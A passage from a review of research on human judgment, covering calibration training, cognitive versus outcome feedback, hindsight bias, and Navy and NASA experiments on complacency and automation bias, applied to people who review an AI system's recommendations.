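Perceptronics listed other changes that had failed, including higher stakes, clearer instructions and plain warnings about overconfidence. Predictions of the coming month's elections and sports results showed almost the same errors as answers about known facts of equal difficulty, which matters because military judgments are often about the future. Making people write down why their chosen answer might be wrong did help. Merely printing a second possible answer beside the first also reduced overconfidence, but in the same experiment asking for reasons on both sides did not. The evidence therefore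 favours making people consider an alternative, but it does not settle how best to do so.

### Training with feedback

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, tried intensive practice. Their first experiment had 11 sessions, each with 200 two-choice general-knowledge questions. After each session, participants received their scores and a graph of their calibration, and an experimenter discussed these with them for five to ten minutes. They improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and later rounds added little. A second experiment with three sessions found the same pattern.

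The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants already used probabilities quite well before training. The 1981 experiment suggests that these people were unusual. The researchers had recruited them through personal contacts, and found far fewer like them among people who answered a newspaper advertisement.

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff then asked whether knowing about overconfidence was enough to correct it. In *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), they gave 500 questions to 12 untrained people, 15 people who had finished the training between three months and a year earlier, and 8 experts who had read the research, including themselves.

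| | Untrained | Trained | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers right | 68% | 67% | 75% |
| Miscalibration (zero is perfect) | 0.0118 | 0.0055 | 0.0100 |
| Share of answers given as certain | 22% | 10% | 8% |
| Share of those that were right | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Rise in confidence per 10-point rise in accuracy | 3.7 points | 3.0 points | 6.0 points |

The untrained group was overconfident by about 6 points. All eight experts were underconfident, by about 7 points on average, so they had overcorrected and were no better calibrated than the untrained group. The trained group had the best calibration. Its members had learned to give lower numbers, but they were no better than the untrained group at adjusting for easy and hard questions. The researchers recognised that this weakened their result. They estimated that the trained group's confidence would match its accuracy on a test where it got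 63 per cent right, while the untrained group would need an easier test, with 78 per cent right. The trained group may have done well only because the test was about as hard as the one it had practised on.

The experts were more sensitive to difficulty than the others, although the final report by Perceptronics wrongly describes them as no different from untrained people. Their confidence still changed by only 6 points for every 10-point change in accuracy, so a reviewer who moves from routine cases to hard ones will probably become overconfident, regardless of any calibration training.

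Lichtenstein herself came to doubt the value of this training. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) concluded that efforts to train people to be calibrated "may be misplaced". It showed that a person whose beliefs obey the laws of probability should always expect to be well calibrated if he learns each outcome before making the next judgment. Without that feedback, he should expect it on a set of similar events only if he regards them as independent. Suppose an analyst makes a hundred judgments that all rest on one informant, whom he thinks 80 per cent likely to be honest. Giving each judgment a probability of 80 per cent is reasonable, but if the informant is either always right or always wrong, then all hundred will be true or none will. Kadane and Lichtenstein still accepted the finding of widespread overconfidence. Their argument limits what a calibration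 score can prove about one person on one set of linked judgments, and many of a supervisor's judgments about a single AI system are linked in this way.

### Training in the subject itself

If calibration practice mostly lowers the confidence people state, teaching them the subject might seem more useful. Stone and Opel compared the two approaches with 84 students who knew little about art. The students looked at 100 slides of paintings and sculptures and judged how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. One group then received performance feedback, in which an experimenter spent two to five minutes going through each student's calibration graph. A second group received environmental feedback, or information about the subject, in a 30-minute art history lecture. (Other researchers treat such information as one part of cognitive feedback.) A third group did an unrelated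 task. All three groups then judged 100 new slides.

Performance feedback cut overconfidence on the hard slides from 19 to 11 points but left discrimination unchanged. On the easy slides, students went from 4 points overconfident to 2 points underconfident. The lecture raised accuracy on the hard slides from 57 to 71 per cent and greatly improved discrimination, but overconfidence stayed at about 18 points. On the easy slides, it raised accuracy by 7 points and confidence by about 14, so overconfidence grew from 4 to 11 points. The rise in overconfidence was significant only on the easy slides, where discrimination did not improve reliably more than it did among students who received no training.

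The lecture still improved the Brier score on both sets of slides, and the group that heard it scored best of the three on the hard slides. By that measure, knowing more helped more than being modest about one's certainty. But half an hour of teaching had also made the students worse at judging their own accuracy, which is dangerous when someone else has to act on their stated confidence. An organisation that teaches its reviewers where an AI system tends to fail should therefore check their confidence as well as their accuracy.

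### Missing causes and first hypotheses

These experiments gave people a list of possible answers to each question, but a supervisor often has to judge whether the list includes the right one. The 1977 progress report by Decisions and Designs describes experiments with fault trees, diagrams that divide the ways a system can fail into branches. A tree for a car that will not start might have branches for the battery, the fuel, the ignition and "all other problems". If someone deletes the ignition branch, its probability should move to "all other problems".

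People, including experienced mechanics, were quite insensitive to such omissions. Extra detail in the branches made little difference to their estimates, but splitting one branch into two made that kind of failure seem more important. The person who draws the diagram can therefore influence the conclusion without stating anything false. Edwards's method is open to the same error. If nobody notices that a hypothesis is missing, the computer divides its probability among the rest.

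The programme also found that people stop looking for causes early. Harriet Shaklee and Fischhoff showed that once one cause explains an event well enough, people judge other possible causes less likely to be involved. They may then give most of the weight to the cause they hear about first, even if it came first by chance.

Martin Tolcott, Freeman Marvin and Paul Lehner found something similar among experienced people in the late 1980s. They gave intelligence analysts at the Army Intelligence Center and School a simulated problem in which everyone received the same reports over time and had to predict where the enemy would attack. In the retrospective that Collyer printed, Tolcott recalled that the analysts' first estimates differed, but that their confidence tended to rise with later information whichever estimate they had started from. Everyone could have had good reason to become more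 confident if the new evidence only ruled out places nobody had chosen, but the analysts also showed an overwhelming tendency to read new information as confirming what they already thought.

Another experiment from the Navy contract suggests how this can happen. Ruth Beyth-Marom and Fischhoff asked people what they would want to know to test a hypothesis against a piece of evidence. Only half wanted to know how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were false. The likelihood ratio can't be calculated without that figure, and an analyst who asks only whether a report fits the expected attack can count it as support for that attack even when it fits a rival plan better.

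Tolcott's team reduced the bias with a brief talk about errors of judgment and with displays that showed how uncertain the positions of enemy units were. Analysts who could choose which items to ask about also paid more attention to contrary evidence than those who simply received reports. The talk's success is a little surprising, since warnings had not reduced overconfidence in the laboratory. It may have worked because it dealt with how to treat new evidence, which analysts can change deliberately, rather than how to put a number on their certainty.

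### Courses for intelligence analysts

Hubbard Decision Research is one company that now sells calibration training. *Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments*, written by someone who attended its webinar, describes the session as essentially a shortened version of the 1980 training exercise. Kelly and Mandel, working for Canada's defence research agency, tested the firm's online course on 70 Canadian intelligence analysts.

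The course takes three to four hours and includes repeated tests with feedback. It also teaches analysts a way to check how sure they are. After giving a range with 90 per cent confidence, an analyst imagines choosing between winning a prize if the true value lies inside the range and having a known 90 per cent chance of winning the same prize. An analyst who prefers the known chance should widen the range. The course also tells analysts to assume that their answer is wrong and explain why, much as the earlier experiments did.

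Before and after the course, the analysts gave ranges for the populations of 20 cities and judged 20 true-or-false statements comparing the sizes of cities. Their ranges were too narrow before the course and better calibrated after it. They were underconfident on the true-or-false statements before the course and more underconfident after it. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had lowered confidence in general and had not made analysts better at monitoring what they knew. The study had no untrained comparison group, so practice may account for some of the change, but the result closely matches what happened to the experts in 1980.

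Lowering everyone's confidence helps only those who are overconfident. Earlier work by Mandel and Alan Barnes on more than 2,000 forecasts by intelligence analysts found underconfidence, and related research found it was greatest where analysts were likely to face strong pressure to account for their judgments. A course that teaches caution could make underconfident analysts' reports less informative. An organisation would need its own records to know whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident, and Kelly and Mandel note that analysts seldom receive timely or comprehensive feedback on their performance.

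Cohen, Freeman and colleagues, in *Training Critical Thinking Skills for Battlefield Situation Assessment*, found that their course avoided that side effect and did not lower Army officers' confidence in their evaluations. *Developing expert political judgment* reports on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6 to 11 per cent. Participants forecast real political events, so the result is more relevant to practical work than results from a quiz on city populations. But the improvement could come from better calibration, better discrimination or both.

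### Confidence in a language model's answers

When an AI model gives the answers, it is easy to confuse the person's calibration with the model's. The older experiments measured a person's calibration as the match between their confidence and the accuracy of their own answers. A model's calibration is the match between the probabilities it attaches to its answers and how often those answers are right. Calibrated trust is a third concept, in which the user's trust in the model rises and falls with the model's actual reliability.

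Suppose a model gives half its answers a 90 per cent chance of being right and the other half a 60 per cent chance, and is right exactly that often, so it is perfectly calibrated. A user who never sees those figures and gives every answer a 75 per cent chance is also correct on average, but cannot tell which answers need checking. The user's Brier score is 0.1875 and the model's is 0.165, where lower is better. The whole difference comes from discrimination, the ability to separate answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. The same user might still be an excellent judge of his own knowledge.

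In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues found that people who read a model's ordinary explanations of its answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions overestimated how often those answers were right. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people's estimates came closer to the model's, and people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

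Part of the users' error therefore came from the model's output, which lacked information that training in self-knowledge could not have supplied. The older courses taught people to judge their own answers, and even that skill transferred poorly between kinds of question. An organisation that wants reviewers to know when a model is right would have to test them on that model's answers, asking how probable it is that each answer is correct and scoring calibration and discrimination separately.

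## Experiments on which feedback improves judgment

Anyone who trains reviewers on an AI system's answers has to decide what feedback to give them after each judgment. Outcome feedback gives them only the right answer. Cognitive feedback shows them how the evidence relates to the truth, how they have been weighing it, and how closely their weighing matches that relationship. Psychologists began comparing these methods in the 1960s and found that the right answer alone often teaches people little.

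### The lens model

Much of this work used the lens model, which Kenneth Hammond and his students in the United States developed from the ideas of the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Suppose an analyst has to estimate how far a smuggler's ship has moved since a patrol last saw it. The analyst knows the ship's speed, the hours since the sighting and the state of the sea. Each of these is a cue, a piece of evidence imperfectly related to the true distance. The analyst sees that distance through the cues, as if through a flawed lens.

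After many such cases, a statistician can calculate the weights on the cues that best predict the ship's true position. The same method, applied to the analyst's estimates, gives the weights that the analyst has in effect been using. Comparing the two sides breaks the analyst's accuracy into parts:

rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

Achievement, rₐ, is the correlation between the judgments and the truth, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The task's predictability, Rₑ, is how closely the best weighted sum of the cues follows the truth. The judge's consistency, Rₛ, is how closely the judgments follow the judge's own weights. The judge's knowledge, G, is the correlation between the predictions from the two sets of weights. The last term, which researchers often leave out, covers anything the judge picks up that weighted sums miss. In that term, C is the correlation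 between the parts of the truth and of the judgments that the weighted sums leave unexplained.

If predictability is 0.8, consistency is 0.7, knowledge is 0.9 and there is no residual term, achievement is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 0.50. Perfect consistency would raise it to 0.72, while perfect knowledge would raise it only to 0.56. This analyst mostly knows how to weigh the evidence but does it differently from one case to the next. A program that consistently applied the analyst's weights would do much better than the analyst. Raising achievement above 0.8 would require better cues or a better way of combining them.

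Hammond and David Summers argued in 1972 that many poor judgments occur because people lack control over how they apply knowledge they already have.

### Right answers in an uncertain task

Hammond, Summers and Deane tested outcome feedback on 30 undergraduates. One group learned the right answer after every trial, another received information about the properties of the task, and a third received both. Students did not need outcome feedback to improve, and it made their performance worse, according to Holzworth's *Annotated Bibliography of Cue Probability Learning Studies* (1999).

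The finding comes from only thirty students, and an earlier experiment supports only half of it. Frederick Todd and Hammond had 72 undergraduates estimate a number from the size of a circle and the positions of a line and a pointer. Students who could compare their own use of the cues with the cues' real value did better than students who saw only the right answers. Adding the right answers to that comparison neither helped nor hurt. The evidence that outcome feedback adds little in these tasks is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does damage.

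Telling people the right answers could make their judgment worse because the truth varies partly by chance. When predictability is 0.8, the cues account for 64 per cent of the variation in the truth and chance for the other 36 per cent. An analyst who weighs every cue perfectly will still be wrong in most cases, and can't tell from a single case whether the cause was bad luck or a bad rule. An analyst who adjusts the rule after each miss becomes less consistent. Berndt Brehmer and Lars-Åke Lindberg found that 96 high-school students became more consistent once the experimenters stopped telling them the answers, with their predictions following a single cue more closely.

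Feedback in real work may also be wrong. In a 1973 experiment, Terry Connolly and a colleague added errors to the "right answers" people received as feedback. Performance fell as the errors grew, mainly because people applied what they had learned less consistently. A reviewer whose only feedback is whether a customer complained has similarly unreliable information.

*Learning in a Probabilistic Environment* (Klayman, 1983), partly funded by the Office of Naval Research, noted that in thirty years of experiments people had seemed "absolutely terrible" at learning from uncertain outcomes. In one study, the best use of three cues would have given a correlation of 0.94 with the truth, but after 200 trials with feedback the average participant had reached 0.21.

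However, the cues in that study had curved relationships to the answer, so a higher value sometimes meant a higher answer and sometimes a lower one. People learn straight-line relationships much better. In another experiment, which used two cues whose higher values always meant higher answers, participants passed 0.70 within 60 trials, against a ceiling of 0.80. Outcome feedback can therefore be enough when the rule is simple and people already expect its general form.

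The problem also occurs outside these laboratory tasks. *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) pooled 607 results on many kinds of feedback. On average, feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, but more than a third of the interventions lowered it.

### Castellan's experiment and the direction of a cue

The obvious remedy is to tell people how useful each cue is. Castellan (1972) tested this on 972 Indiana University students in *The Effect of Different Types of Feedback in Multiple-Cue Probability Learning*, a study funded by the National Institute of Mental Health. On each of 300 trials, students saw a square or a triangle made of vertical or horizontal bars and predicted whether an arrow would point left or right. All of them then saw the correct arrow.

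Most groups also received a five-second message every 10 or 20 trials. Depending on the group, the message showed the correct weight for each cue, the weight the student had been giving it, both sets of weights, or the student's percentage of correct answers. Some messages covered only the latest trials, some covered all trials so far, and some students received both versions.

Castellan concluded that no type of message improved performance and that every type except the percentage score lowered it. The first conclusion is secure. The task had two versions, and in the last hundred trials the students without messages were right 74 per cent of the time in the first and 71 per cent in the second. Averages in the groups with messages ranged from 70 to 77 per cent in the first version and from 66 to 72 per cent in the second. A student who always followed the more useful cue would have been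 right about 80 per cent of the time in either version.

The evidence of harm is weaker. The type of message did not systematically change the share of correct answers. It did affect how often students chose the likelier arrow for each combination of cues, but mostly in the early trials. The pattern also differed between the two versions. In one of them, the students who saw percentage scores were the furthest from the best policy.

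Other researchers had found that information about the cues helped. Their tasks usually involved quantities, such as predicting a number from other numbers, whereas Castellan's involved categories. To explain the disagreement, Weston, Newell and colleagues (2009) ran three experiments, reported in *The effectiveness of feedback in multiple-cue probability learning*. They showed that feedback helps with categories if people can use it to infer which category each cue indicates.

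Castellan's messages did not make this clear. A student who read that the direction of the bars had a weight of 0.6 knew that it mattered, but not whether vertical bars meant left or right. When the cue and the answer are both quantities, a positive weight shows that a higher cue value means a higher answer. People in the 2009 experiments seem to have formed a simple additive rule from whether each cue raised or lowered the answer, even though the true relationship was more complicated.

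An earlier study by Hammond, which Castellan describes, fits this account. Hammond told people how curved relationships worked, and a graph or a verbal description helped them but a correlation coefficient did not. By the same reasoning, telling a reviewer that an AI system makes more errors on long documents is more useful than saying that document length "matters" to its accuracy.

### Which part of cognitive feedback works

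Cognitive feedback has three components. Task information describes how the cues relate to the truth, cognitive information describes how the person has been using the cues, and functional validity information describes how well the person's judgments match the truth. In *Task information, cognitive information, or functional validity information*, Balzer, Sulsky and colleagues (1992) asked 133 undergraduates to predict how many games baseball teams would win. A week later, the students received different combinations of the three components and made the predictions again.

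Every group that received task information did significantly better than a group with no feedback, but students who learned only about their own weights did not. Adding either of the other components to task information brought no further gain. Earlier experiments had similar results. In 1965, J. R. Newton had people predict students' grades from four cues, and accuracy improved only in the groups that learned how useful the cues were. Lars Nystedt and David Magnusson found in 1973 that people who knew the value of each test they were judging from gained nothing more from learning their own weights.

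One reason may be that people already know roughly how they weigh evidence. Brehmer and a colleague gave 60 undergraduates a fictitious medical diagnosis task. The students could not work out the best weights from experience, but they could quite accurately report the weights they used, so a chart of these would have given them little new information.

The value of task information also depends on what people believe beforehand. Adelman (1981) found that cognitive feedback worked better than outcome feedback when the subject matter gave no hint of how the cues worked, even in a perfectly predictable task. People have less to learn when the subject matter suggests the right rule, but they may keep to a wrong rule if it suggests one. P. M. Miller told hundreds of students, clinicians and statisticians exactly how three cues correlated with examination results, then gave some of them false labels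 for the cues. Everyone except the statisticians did worse when the labels clashed with the correlations they had just read.

### Navy analysts on a drug-smuggling problem

Most of these participants were students. Krotow (1992), in *The Impact of Cognitive Feedback on the Performance of Intelligence Analysts*, ran an experiment at the Naval Postgraduate School with 24 serving Navy personnel who averaged five and a half years of experience in analysis. They read sets of messages about a ship suspected of carrying cocaine from Colombia and chose the square on a Caribbean chart where it was most likely to be. Each block contained 40 such problems.

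The messages gave the ship's speed, the hours since the last contact, the weather and the distance to Cuban naval units. The computer calculated the true position by weighting the first three cues equally and adding some random error. The distance to Cuban units had a negligible effect, although an analyst might well have thought it important.

Krotow randomly assigned 12 analysts to each of two groups. One group could ask only for the correct positions. The other could also call up charts of their own weights and the computer's, and a list of the positions they would have chosen if they had applied their own weights consistently.

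| | Cognitive and outcome feedback | Outcome feedback only |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.841 | 0.658 |
| Consistency | 0.914 | 0.811 |
| Knowledge | 0.967 | 0.717 |

The larger difference is in knowledge, as one would expect if task information caused most of the improvement. But the two groups did not have equal opportunity to use their feedback. Analysts could not change an answer after seeing the correct positions, whereas those with cognitive feedback could check the charts and revise their answers as often as they liked before asking for the correct positions. An analyst could raise the consistency score just by copying the list on the screen. The experiment therefore shows how well analysts perform with this help, but not whether they learned anything they could use without it.

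The thesis reports that a difference in achievement this large had less than one chance in ten thousand of arising by luck, but its printed test value corresponds to about 6 per cent. Recalculating from the averages and standard deviations gives just under 1 per cent, if those deviations describe the 12 analysts in each group, so the difference is probably real. The averages also fit the lens model poorly. For the group with outcome feedback, knowledge times consistency is 0.58, which is the highest achievement the model allows without a residual term, even if the task is perfectly predictable. The reported achievement is 0.658, and averaging over people could account for only a small part of the gap.

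The analysts rated both kinds of feedback as moderately helpful. Balzer and colleagues likewise found no difference in how students rated the feedback components, although only task information had improved their predictions. Asking reviewers which feedback they find useful is therefore a poor way to choose which feedback to give.

### Learning without a teacher

Supervisors seldom receive a chart of the correct weights, so they have to learn mostly from experience. Klayman thought the standard experiments made this look harder than it is, because participants were given a few cues and had to work out the exact rule. In real work, people can improve by noticing a new cue, even if they never weigh it precisely.

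Twelve students spent about ten hours over seven days working with a computer display on which geometric figures could stop a moving point. Six features affected where the point stopped, and the students had to discover four of them. They could draw their own figures and run tests before each scored session. Their predictions improved gradually, mainly because they found more of the relevant features, and most students were still improving at the end.

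The study had no comparison group, so its results don't establish which of the changes mattered. Klayman left open whether people needed to run experiments or could have learned as much by watching. But a reviewer who can try altered cases on an AI system, for example by changing one fact in an application to see whether the recommendation changes, has an opportunity that participants in the older studies lacked.

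### Hindsight bias

Even when people learn the outcome, they may draw the wrong lesson from it. In *Hindsight*, a report for ARPA and the Navy, Fischhoff (1974) gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some did not learn how it ended. The others each read one of four endings: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or one of two kinds of stalemate. Everyone then judged how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

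Reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds people gave it, whether or not the report was true. An outcome given a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) by people who did not know the ending would rise to about 33 per cent (odds of 1 to 2). Reading the outcome also changed how much weight people gave the evidence. Those who read that the Gurkhas had won gave great importance to the British troops' suffering from heat and cold, which people who did not know the ending thought relatively minor.

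Asking people to ignore the outcome did not solve the problem. In a second experiment, people tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, but still claimed they would have expected it. In a third, they said other people would have expected it too. Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth then tested how well people remembered their own forecasts. Just before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, people had estimated the chances of various events. Up to six months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not.

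Fischhoff applied this to an Oregon prison warden who had let a model prisoner out on an overnight pass. The prisoner escaped, and a local newspaper found that his record plainly showed he could not be trusted. A useful lesson for the warden was that nobody can reliably predict how prisoners on release will behave, and that the scheme should allow for this. The apparent lesson, to refuse passes to prisoners who were obviously going to escape, was useless as advice.

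Hindsight bias can affect how people respond when a reviewer approves a bad AI recommendation. Once they know about the error, the warning signs seem obvious, so the reviewer resolves to be more careful and the manager blames carelessness. Neither asks whether those signs would have distinguished the bad recommendation from the many sound ones that looked just like it. Decisions and Designs told DARPA in 1977 that this bias limits what decision makers learn from their past actions.

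According to the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people may remember earlier judgments that were recent and precisely stated, but apparently cannot accurately reconstruct how they used to think. A written record offers some protection against this. Before learning the outcome, a reviewer can write down how likely a recommendation is to be wrong, and why, and later compare the outcome with that note instead of a revised memory.

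### Outcomes that nobody sees

Hillel Einhorn and Robin Hogarth, who held the Navy contract that supported Klayman's work, also pointed out that people usually see how the options they accept turn out, but not how the ones they rejected would have turned out. Their experience can therefore look like evidence of skill even when they have none.

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. A reviewer approves half of them by tossing a coin.

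| | Advice right | Advice wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, outcome seen | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| Rejected, outcome not seen | 40 | 10 | 80% |

The reviewer cannot tell good recommendations from bad ones, but he may conclude that his judgment is good because he sees that 80 per cent of the recommendations he approved turned out well. He approved 40 good recommendations and rejected 10 bad ones, so only 50 of his 100 decisions were correct, whereas approving everything would have given 80. About 80 per cent of his approvals would also have turned out well if he had approved ten or ninety recommendations at random, because the figure measures only the AI system's accuracy.

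This kind of feedback is also one-sided. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the reviewer missed 6 errors and made 98 needless objections. If nobody follows up the objections, he will eventually learn about the errors he missed, but he won't find out that the 98 objections were needless. All the feedback he gets will therefore encourage him to object more often, even though he already objects too much.

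An organisation can correct this by checking whether a random sample of rejected recommendations were right. If the coin-tossing reviewer's employer checked 20 of the 50 he rejected, it would find that about 16 were right, the same proportion as among those he approved. This is easy when someone can check the facts without acting on the advice, as with a rejected reading of a medical scan. It is much harder for a rejected recommendation to attack, because nobody can safely find out what would have happened.

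### Feedback about the aid

The lens model also applies to a decision aid, because the aid combines cues using its own weights. Younho Seong and Ann Bisantz applied the model this way to study cognitive feedback that shows users how an aid's judgments relate to the cues and to the truth. With this feedback, users can learn where the aid's advice needs correcting, as well as how often it is right.

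An aid for the smuggling problem might use the ship's speed and the time since contact but ignore the weather. If the three cues are unrelated and equally important, and the task's predictability is 0.8, the aid's achievement is about 0.65. A reviewer who knows about the omission and adjusts correctly for the weather could raise it to 0.80. A reviewer who knows only the aid's average accuracy can decide how much to trust it overall, but has no reason to trust it less in a storm.

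Outcome feedback would reveal the omission slowly. In this example, weather accounts for about 37 per cent of the variation in the aid's errors and chance accounts for the rest, so a reviewer who saw the errors one at a time would have to pick out the effect of weather from a lot of random variation. A chart comparing the aid's errors in calm and rough seas would show the effect directly.

Unlike cognitive feedback, an explanation attached to an AI system's answer usually gives only the reasons for one recommendation, without showing how often such reasons have led to correct answers. This may help explain why the longer explanations that Steyvers and colleagues tested misled people, while wording that reflected the model's confidence helped them.

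## Experiments on monitoring automation that rarely fails

Knowing where an automated system tends to fail helps only if the supervisor is watching when it fails. In the early 1990s Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues at the Catholic University of America, funded by the Navy and NASA, measured how many failures people miss when they have other work to do. NASA's system for reporting flight incidents already had a code for complacency, which its manual described as self-satisfaction "based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". But nobody had shown in an experiment that complacency made people miss things.

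### Steady and varying reliability

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported two experiments in which 40 people flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) had already described the first experiment to the Navy. In that experiment, 24 participants each completed four half-hour sessions. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, while a computer monitored four temperature and pressure gauges.

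In every ten-minute block, 16 faults pushed a pointer away from the middle of its gauge. Usually the computer turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told participants to concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. They also said that the computer was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch any faults it missed.

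| Reliability of the computer | Faults it caught per block | Faults left for the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high | 14 of 16 | 2 |
| Constant, low | 9 of 16 | 7 |
| Varying | 9 and 14 in alternate blocks | 7 and 2 in alternate blocks |

In the first ten minutes, people whose computer had constant reliability did about as well as those whose computer's reliability varied, but they did worse in every later block. By the fifth block, people with the varying computer were catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. People with the constant computer averaged only about 32 per cent, although people caught over 75 per cent of faults when they watched the gauges without automation. The constant-reliability and manual figures come from Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a collection of papers from the Navy's research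 on cockpit automation.

If the 32 per cent applies equally to both constant groups, the less reliable computer and its supervisor together caught about 70 per cent of all faults, a smaller share than people caught without automation. The more reliable computer and its supervisor caught about 91 per cent, and the computer detected nearly all of those itself.

For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched the automatic detection off. People who had worked with constant reliability then caught more faults than before, but still fewer than those who had worked with varying reliability.

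The two constant-reliability groups did not differ significantly, which surprised the researchers. This result is weak evidence that the level of reliability doesn't matter, because the more reliable computer left each person only two faults per block to catch, and a moderate difference could easily have gone unnoticed in groups of this size.

The second experiment removed the joystick and fuel-tank tasks, so people had only the gauges to monitor. They detected the computer's failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varying. The complacency in the first experiment therefore depended on people having other tasks to do at the same time. This is encouraging for an organisation whose reviewers do nothing but review, though the sessions lasted half an hour and failures were frequent.

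Two failures every ten minutes is a high rate for real equipment. The 1992 report suggested that complacency could also limit performance when a 99 per cent reliable system fails, but the experiment did not test such a system. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer in 1996 with automation that failed only once in a session. People were more likely to catch the failure if it came early in the session than if it came late.

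### Short returns to manual work

The Navy was interested in monitoring because it wanted to know whether a cockpit computer should pass tasks back and forth with the pilot, an arrangement called adaptive automation. One possible benefit was that a period of manual work would renew the pilot's attention to the automated task.

In one experiment in Morrison's collection, 18 people did the same three tasks, with the computer again watching the gauges. For the first 40 minutes they caught about 35 per cent of its failures. One group then watched the gauges without automation for ten minutes. A second group did so only if its members had been catching too few failures, and a third continued with automation. When the automation resumed, the first two groups caught an average of about 62 per cent of failures. It made little difference whether the manual period came on a fixed schedule or in response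 to poor monitoring. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) also found this in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*.

The improvement faded over the following blocks. In another experiment, people returned to manual work twice, about half an hour apart, and their detection stayed higher than it had been before the first return. Experienced pilots started with better detection but showed the same pattern. Eight pilots caught about 70 per cent of faults by hand and about 55 per cent of the computer's failures. In a separate test, a period of manual work helped pilots too.

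Whether such a break is worthwhile depends on how many faults the automation catches. If the computer catches 14 of 16 faults and its supervisor catches 35 per cent of the other two, together they catch 14.7. The person alone catches about 12 during a manual block, so the break means missing nearly three more faults. If the supervisor afterwards catches 62 per cent of the faults the computer misses, the pair gains only about half a fault per block, and the improvement would have to last for 50 minutes to make up the loss. When the computer catches only 9 of 16 faults, the manual block loses nothing, because the person alone does slightly better than the pair.

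That arithmetic applies only if the computer is idle during the break. If it kept working in the background and corrected whatever the person missed, the practice would have almost no downside. An organisation could do something similar with an AI system by asking reviewers to judge some cases before they see its answer, although the Navy experiments did not test this.

Frequent switching may itself impair performance. In another experiment from the programme, either people chose when to hand the joystick task to the computer for two minutes at a time, or the computer took it over automatically. Preliminary results showed worse performance in sessions with more switches, though the loss was smaller when people chose. In the other study that the 1992 report describes, automating one task for ten minutes at a time helped people with some of the others at first, and their performance did not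 suffer when they took the task back.

### Errors of omission and commission

Gauge-monitoring experiments test whether people notice a problem when the automation gives no alert. An aid that gives instructions can also lead people to take a wrong action. Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied both kinds of error under the name automation bias. An omission error is failing to act because the aid gave no prompt. A commission error is following a wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

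Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students. They tracked a target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters told them the aid could be wrong but the gauges and the map were always right. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

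| Average per person | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 ordinary events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Misses on the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.9 | |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Only one student with the aid resisted all six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed every one. The unaided group's almost perfect score on the six unannounced events is partly due to generous marking, which counted any response, even the wrong one. The same rule applied to both groups, so it does not explain the difference between them.

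Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. They gained about 11 correct responses on ordinary events and lost about 6 on the events where the aid failed. The aid was therefore worth having unless a mistake on one of those events did more than about 1.8 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, which might well be the case in a cockpit or a hospital.

Excessive faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because students underestimated its accuracy. Its instructions were right 94 per cent of the time, but students put the figure at 82 per cent. They still followed it when the gauges showed that it was wrong. Students who thought the aid had given more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but this could be because those who checked the gauges noticed more of its mistakes.

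### A second person, a warning, a duty to explain

Skitka then tested several remedies on 144 students, who worked either alone or in pairs. In the pairs, one student flew and the other helped watch the displays while doing multiplication problems. Some students were told they could check the aid's instructions, and others were told they must. A third group also learned about the two types of error and how to avoid them. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

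Adding a second person did not reduce the number of missed events. On average, students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31 per cent. If two people each missed that share independently, both would miss the same event about 10 per cent of the time. The calculations for second reviewers assume such independence, but these pairs showed no sign of it. The arithmetic problems may have kept the co-pilot too busy, or each student may have left the checking to the other. Skitka also mentions a study of pilots in two-person crews, who made the same errors, but it had no lone pilots for comparison.

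The "Verify" prompt and the order to check every instruction did not help either. Teaching students about the errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.8 to 2.6 out of six. It did not reduce errors of omission, a result that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick repeated in their journal article. One possible reason is that a wrong instruction can prompt a trained person to be suspicious, but there is no such prompt when the system gives no instruction.

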